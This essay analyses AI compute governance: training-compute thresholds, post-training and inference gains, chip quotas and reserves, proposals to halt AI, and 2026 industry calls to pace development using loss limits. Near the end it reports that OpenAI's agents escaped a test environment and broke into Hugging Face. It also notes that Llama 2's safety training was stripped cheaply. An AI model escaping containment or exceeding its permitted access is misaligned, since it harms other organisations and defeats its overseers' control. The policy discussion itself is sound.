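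For image recognition, algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If language models improved at the same rate, after about fourteen months a developer could match the capabilities of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations using fewer than 10^25. The new model would fall below the EU's threshold.

Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, in which a given capability becomes affordable to more and more people. The same improvements also have a performance effect, because each developer gets a better model for the money it already spends. If everyone has the new methods, the largest spenders stay ahead and usually reach a dangerous capability first. Governments then have some time to prepare before others can reproduce it. The lead shrinks where performance has a ceiling, and it disappears at once if the leader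 publishes its model's weights. In some fields, perhaps biotechnology, even a better model may not help defenders much.

So a threshold can help a regulator see what the leading developers are about to produce, but it cannot contain a capability once it has spread. To keep covering models of the same capability, the regulator would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and would soon be supervising start-ups and academics. It would have to raise the threshold to keep tracking only the leading developers. Erben and colleagues prefer this second approach and want thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend that the EU move to 10^26 operations, which would exclude the example model, and review the number twice a year.

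Their worry about numbers is well founded. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 operations, the range is 45 to 148, with a median of 81. At the 10^25 median, the EU's evaluation unit would have between four and five models per person with its present staff. A threshold that moved with the largest training run would cover only about 14 to 16 models a year, but developers could not be sure in advance whether their models would be covered.

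### Should later training count?

After pre-training, the first large run on broad data, developers improve a model through post-training. They may fine-tune it on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because the known scaling laws described pre-training and measuring every fine-tuned version again would be very burdensome. Fine-tuning also used little compute, usually about 1% of the amount used in pre-training and at most about 14% in any large model they knew of.

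They knew that these later steps could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. But they expected the leaders to benefit too, so they thought post-training was unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others that had orders of magnitude more pre-training.

The 1% figure soon became outdated. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, which they admit they would probably not have expected a year earlier. Heim is an author of both the advice to exclude post-training and the advice to include it. The 2025 study would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's weights, including work that depends on the model's current state. To reduce bookkeeping, developers could leave out minor steps that together make up less than 20% of the total.

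AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, shows why this wider definition is needed. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the operations. Reinforcement learning for language models is similar, because the model must produce many answers before the developer can reward the good ones.

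For the example model, though, a 20% share makes little difference. If 3 × 10^25 operations were 80% of the total, the total would be 3.75 × 10^25, which is on the same side of both thresholds. The more serious problem is how much those extra operations can improve a model. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as the original training. They argue that if developers could keep improving an old model with so little compute, compute thresholds would stop working as a preventive tool. They saw no sign of this in 2025, because training runs were still growing four- to fivefold a year.

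### Can a model gain ability after training?

Counting all the training compute still leaves out inference. A developer or user can let a model reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and choose the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that this could make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it. A government could count inference too, but then the same model would be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. The effect has limits, since an older model such as GPT-4 might be unable to make use of 100,000 times more inference.

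By June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and GovAI had described more examples in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026). One technique let a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek's V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Abilities can also come from the software around a model. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. A government might also extend a model's abilities by adding secret data that the developer didn't have when testing the model.

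The 2024 claim about leapfrogging may well still hold as a prediction about who is ahead, because a good score on some benchmarks does not make a small model equal to a large one in general, and the leaders can buy more inference too. But someone who wants to attack a hospital's computers needs only a model that is good enough, and extra inference brings more models up to that level. A threshold is therefore a better guide to where a dangerous ability will first appear than to how many people can get hold of it.

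Goemans and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about all rules that rely on testing a model before release. They would keep these rules and add others for the products built on models, for AI agents, for cloud services and for the companies themselves. Nine of the eleven authors work for a company that such rules would cover, though their proposals would increase its regulation. If regulators supervise the company, its duties need not change each time it finds a new way to improve a model. California's SB 53 already does some of this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers that train a model above 10^26 operations and have annual revenue of more than $500 million.

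## Do the authors reject using compute to slow AI?

Sastry and colleagues neither recommend using compute to slow AI nor rule it out. The identity checks and thresholds described so far let a developer continue once it has identified itself, reported its model and tested it. But Sastry and colleagues also list "Changing the overall pace of AI progress" among the uses of allocation, and they call compute a powerful lever for it. They call it "an important open question" whether it would be wise to give policymakers such a power, and under what conditions.

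Governments can use compute to speed AI up as well as slow it down. Those that supported chip factories have probably sped it up already, and could do more through tax breaks or by buying chips themselves. The authors expect this to get harder as private spending on compute grows.

The paper first notes that slowing AI down would have extremely high opportunity costs, then reports the reasons other people have given for doing it. One is that if the leading developers cannot protect their models from terrorists or hostile states, it might be right to slow down, pause, or even destroy software that could be stolen. Another is that AI might advance faster than the work on making it safe, or faster than society can absorb it. The paper presents these as conditions that might justify slowing down, and does not say whether any of them held in 2024.

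The authors also note that a company that pauses alone may achieve little, because its competitors don't have to follow. The same is true of a group of countries. Rules that bind everyone would solve this, but the authors see reason to doubt that rival blocs would agree to them.

### A quota and a reserve

The simpler of the paper's two designs is a compute quota, a legal limit on how many AI chips manufacturers may produce each year. It would cap the compute available for AI and slow its growth, which might give safety research time to catch up.

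The authors call a quota on chip production crude. Scarcity would raise prices, and the buyers who already struggle to afford compute would suffer most. The authors think chipmakers would probably lose money and lobby against a quota. Producers sometimes profit from a limit on output, but the few companies in this market can already largely set their own prices. A quota would also discourage investment in new factories, which take years to build, so a government that later changed its mind might wait years for more chips. And because a quota doesn't control who gets the chips, the richest buyers would outbid the others, whether or not they were careful.

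The alternative is a compute reserve, a public body that would buy most or all of the best AI chips at market price and control how fast they reach everyone else. Manufacturers could still sell everything they made, so they would keep building factories. The American government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first. The reserve could then resell the chips or rent them out, and refuse large orders from buyers it had not vetted. In the meantime, it could earn some money back by using them for graphics or low-risk AI projects. The authors compare it to the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, OPEC and central banks.

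They also sketch how the reserve might work. It would review the evidence every six months. If it found that AI was moving somewhat too fast for society, it might fill only half of each order from the previous six months, buy the other half itself, and keep those chips for at least another six months. It could also publish the safety measures that developers and governments should work on before the next review.

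A simple example suggests that the reserve would slow AI only modestly. Suppose AI companies own 100 units of compute and order 50 more every six months. After a year they would normally own 200. If the reserve held back half of each order, they would own 150, which is still 50% growth. If better algorithms also halved the compute needed for a given result every nine months, as they once did in image recognition, the companies' effective compute would grow about 3.8-fold in the year instead of fivefold. The paper acknowledges that a reserve would only slow AI down, because it would not restrict existing chips or algorithms. To halt AI development, a government would have to release nothing from the reserve and also control the chips already in data centres.

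The reserve would be expensive, too. Governments would pay for the chips up front, and their purchases would probably raise the price for everyone. If computing power per dollar doubles every two to two and a half years, the chips would also lose roughly a quarter of their value, compared with new ones, in a year of storage. Letting a few officials decide how fast a whole technology advances may be a bigger problem than the expense. The authors write that society rarely gives policymakers that kind of power, and that the power "could doubtless be misused in many ways".

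### How the paper's risks and safeguards favour oversight

The paper never says that oversight is better than slowing AI down. That preference is inferred, mostly from its chapter on what could go wrong.

Monitoring can expose people's private lives and companies' trade secrets, including details that only a few employees at an AI lab know. A leak from the regulator could intensify the race that officials hoped to calm.

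AI companies still worry about this. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave the evaluation group METR unusual access to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

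Central control over large clusters also has political risks. A company might capture the regulator and use it against competitors, or a government might use the control to suppress dissent. Buyers who cannot get chips legally may smuggle them or use many weaker ones, and a country may try to build a separate supply chain, as China has. Sastry and colleagues expect the most evasion where rules severely restrict access to chips or intrude on privacy. A developer has much less reason to cheat if it only has to report a training run than if it is refused chips.

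Some dangers involve too little compute for either approach to catch. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

The authors propose five safeguards:

- Leave out small-scale computing and chips that are not meant for AI.
- Protect privacy, ideally with technology that tells a regulator only whether a job complied with the rules.
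- Use compute controls only where prevention is justified, for example against harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards.
- Review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
- Limit by law what regulators may do and demand, and add checks such as judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and public reports.

The first of these is practical because only about one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was an AI chip, so a regulator could ignore almost every computer in the world. The authors warn that this may change if people learn to train large models on many linked gaming chips.

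An identity check on a few dozen customers fits these safeguards easily, but a quota or a reserve fits them badly because either would raise prices for every buyer of AI chips, including hospitals and universities. However, the third safeguard would allow very strong measures if the danger were catastrophic and close. A reader who believes the danger is that serious and close could accept all five safeguards and still want a slowdown.

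### Heim's own view in 2023

Lennart Heim, one of the paper's lead authors, had spoken more favorably of slowing down eight months earlier, in the podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He said that recent progress had caught everybody by surprise and that "going more slowly and more sanely would be a great way forward".

He also described how governments might agree to cap the compute used to train a model. If reaching the cap took about 5,000 chips for six months, they could monitor everyone who wanted that many chips and perhaps refuse some of them. He thought that probably fewer than 30 organisations were then ordering more than 1,000 chips for a few months.

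But he thought it would be hard to win support for a cap, because people would have to believe that a model's mere existence is dangerous to forbid it before it is trained, and most only want to stop developers from releasing it. He saw compute as "mostly about monitoring" and about letting developers prove they had kept their promises. He also worried that some of these mechanisms could help create a surveillance state. On China, he cautiously supported export controls as a way to dampen the race, but would have preferred treaties.

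Wiblin doubted that any of this would last. He asked when an individual could train a model like GPT-4 for $100,000, when the original had cost about $100 million. That is a thousandfold fall in cost, or about ten halvings. Heim assumed that better algorithms would halve the cost every year and better chips every two years, which makes one and a half halvings a year:

10 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 6.7 years

Heim rounded this to seven or eight years and thought even that was probably too soon. Labs had begun to keep their methods secret, and chip memory was improving more slowly than chip speed.

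So Heim thinks compute governance only gains time, and other measures have to follow. He hoped governments and large companies would still have better models than criminals and could use them for defence. For example, an AI lab might tell the public which software flaws its new model could exploit, and release the model only after people had fixed them. He also wanted data centres to have an emergency off switch. Wiblin replied that AI defenders might have to fight AI attackers too fast for any human to follow, which he found terrifying. Heim admitted that he had no firm answer. The 2024 paper similarly concludes that society should use the compute it can govern to prepare for what people will do with compute outside its control.

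This plan is hard to reconcile with a slowdown, though Heim does not say so in the interview. If safety depends on defenders having the best models, a cap that slows only the leading developers erodes the defenders' lead by letting others catch up. The delay helps only if society uses it to build defences that do not depend on that lead, or if the cap also slows the followers.

### Would the same machinery serve a halt?

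The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about AI more capable than any human, has proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt the development of such systems. Members would cap training compute, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban some kinds of research.

MIRI's case starts from alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what people intend. If developers are not on track to solve it in time, visibility does not remove the danger. A regulator could know who is training a catastrophic model, on which chips and until what date, and still have no rule requiring the developer to stop. This is a strong objection to any scheme that only requires reporting. Sastry and colleagues discuss enforcement too, but their paper prescribes no particular policies, so it contains no rule requiring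 developers to stop.

Other critics think oversight already goes too far. The paper cites Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, and Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, for the worry that monitoring threatens civil liberties and that central control of compute is dangerous. One can take this worry further than the paper does. The intentions of the government that sets up a registry matter little, because a later government inherits the list of every large cluster and the power to shut any of them down. It could then decide who may build AI by changing a rule. Legal safeguards would slow such a government down, but the legislature could repeal them.

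How much of the machinery would really carry over? A government could use the same registry and monitoring to make developers test their models, or to enforce a cap. The paper's own analogy with uranium supports this. Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of who makes the material and where it goes, and the same accounts let a country run power stations and show that it is not building bombs. (Chips are harder to follow in one respect, since they give off no radiation for a port inspector to detect.)

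But a halt would be much harder to enforce than oversight. Oversight is still useful if it finds nine out of ten frontier developers, while a halt that misses the tenth may put that developer in the lead. Inspectors would also have to establish that a cluster supposedly serving users was not secretly training a model, which Heim called "proof of non-training" in 2023 and regarded as an open research problem. Like any fixed threshold, the cap would have to fall as algorithms improved, until inspectors were monitoring the small computers that the paper's first safeguard exempts. MIRI's ban on some research would delay that, but a chip registry cannot detect new algorithmic ideas.

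The critics are therefore right that oversight would make a later halt easier, but a government would still need new legal powers and far more intrusive inspections to impose one. Those who want a halt still have good reason to support a registry, because without it, rivals that agreed to pause would largely have to trust each other.

### Limiting capability instead of compute

In 2026 AI developers themselves began to ask for ways to slow or pause AI development. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI if it ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder points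 out that the statement did not call for a pause. The signatories argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, which is the obstacle the 2024 paper had described.

OpenAI had a more immediate reason, because its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work in response. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

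In November, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI models, using a shared measure called perplexity, Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

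Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p_i is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, and the passage has N tokens, then:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p_i)

perplexity = e^loss

Better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were picking at random from eight options.

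A regulator would have to tighten a compute cap each time algorithms improved, but not a limit on loss, because loss measures the result of training rather than the compute put into it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator known as Tenobrus who prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

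Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He says that under Pachocki's plan, each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It reflects only pre-training, so it misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at science and coding. Labs could also game it, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

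That last drawback is serious because a lab could stop pre-training just short of the limit and then keep improving the model by reinforcement learning without changing the score. The reinforcement learning would at least count toward a cap on total training compute.

Loss is also much harder for an outsider to check. A cloud provider can work out from the bill the most compute a customer could have used. To check loss, an inspector would need the pre-trained model, a test text that the developer had not prepared for, and some assurance that the lab had no better model elsewhere. That might work between companies that want to cooperate, but it would not reveal a lab that had never admitted to training a model. To find such a lab, a government would still have to look for the chips.

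A workable scheme would probably need both compute, to find the large training runs, and capability measures, to decide which of them should wait. Anthropic has already moved some way towards combining the two. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. The company also plans to give outside evaluators the access they need to check the figures.
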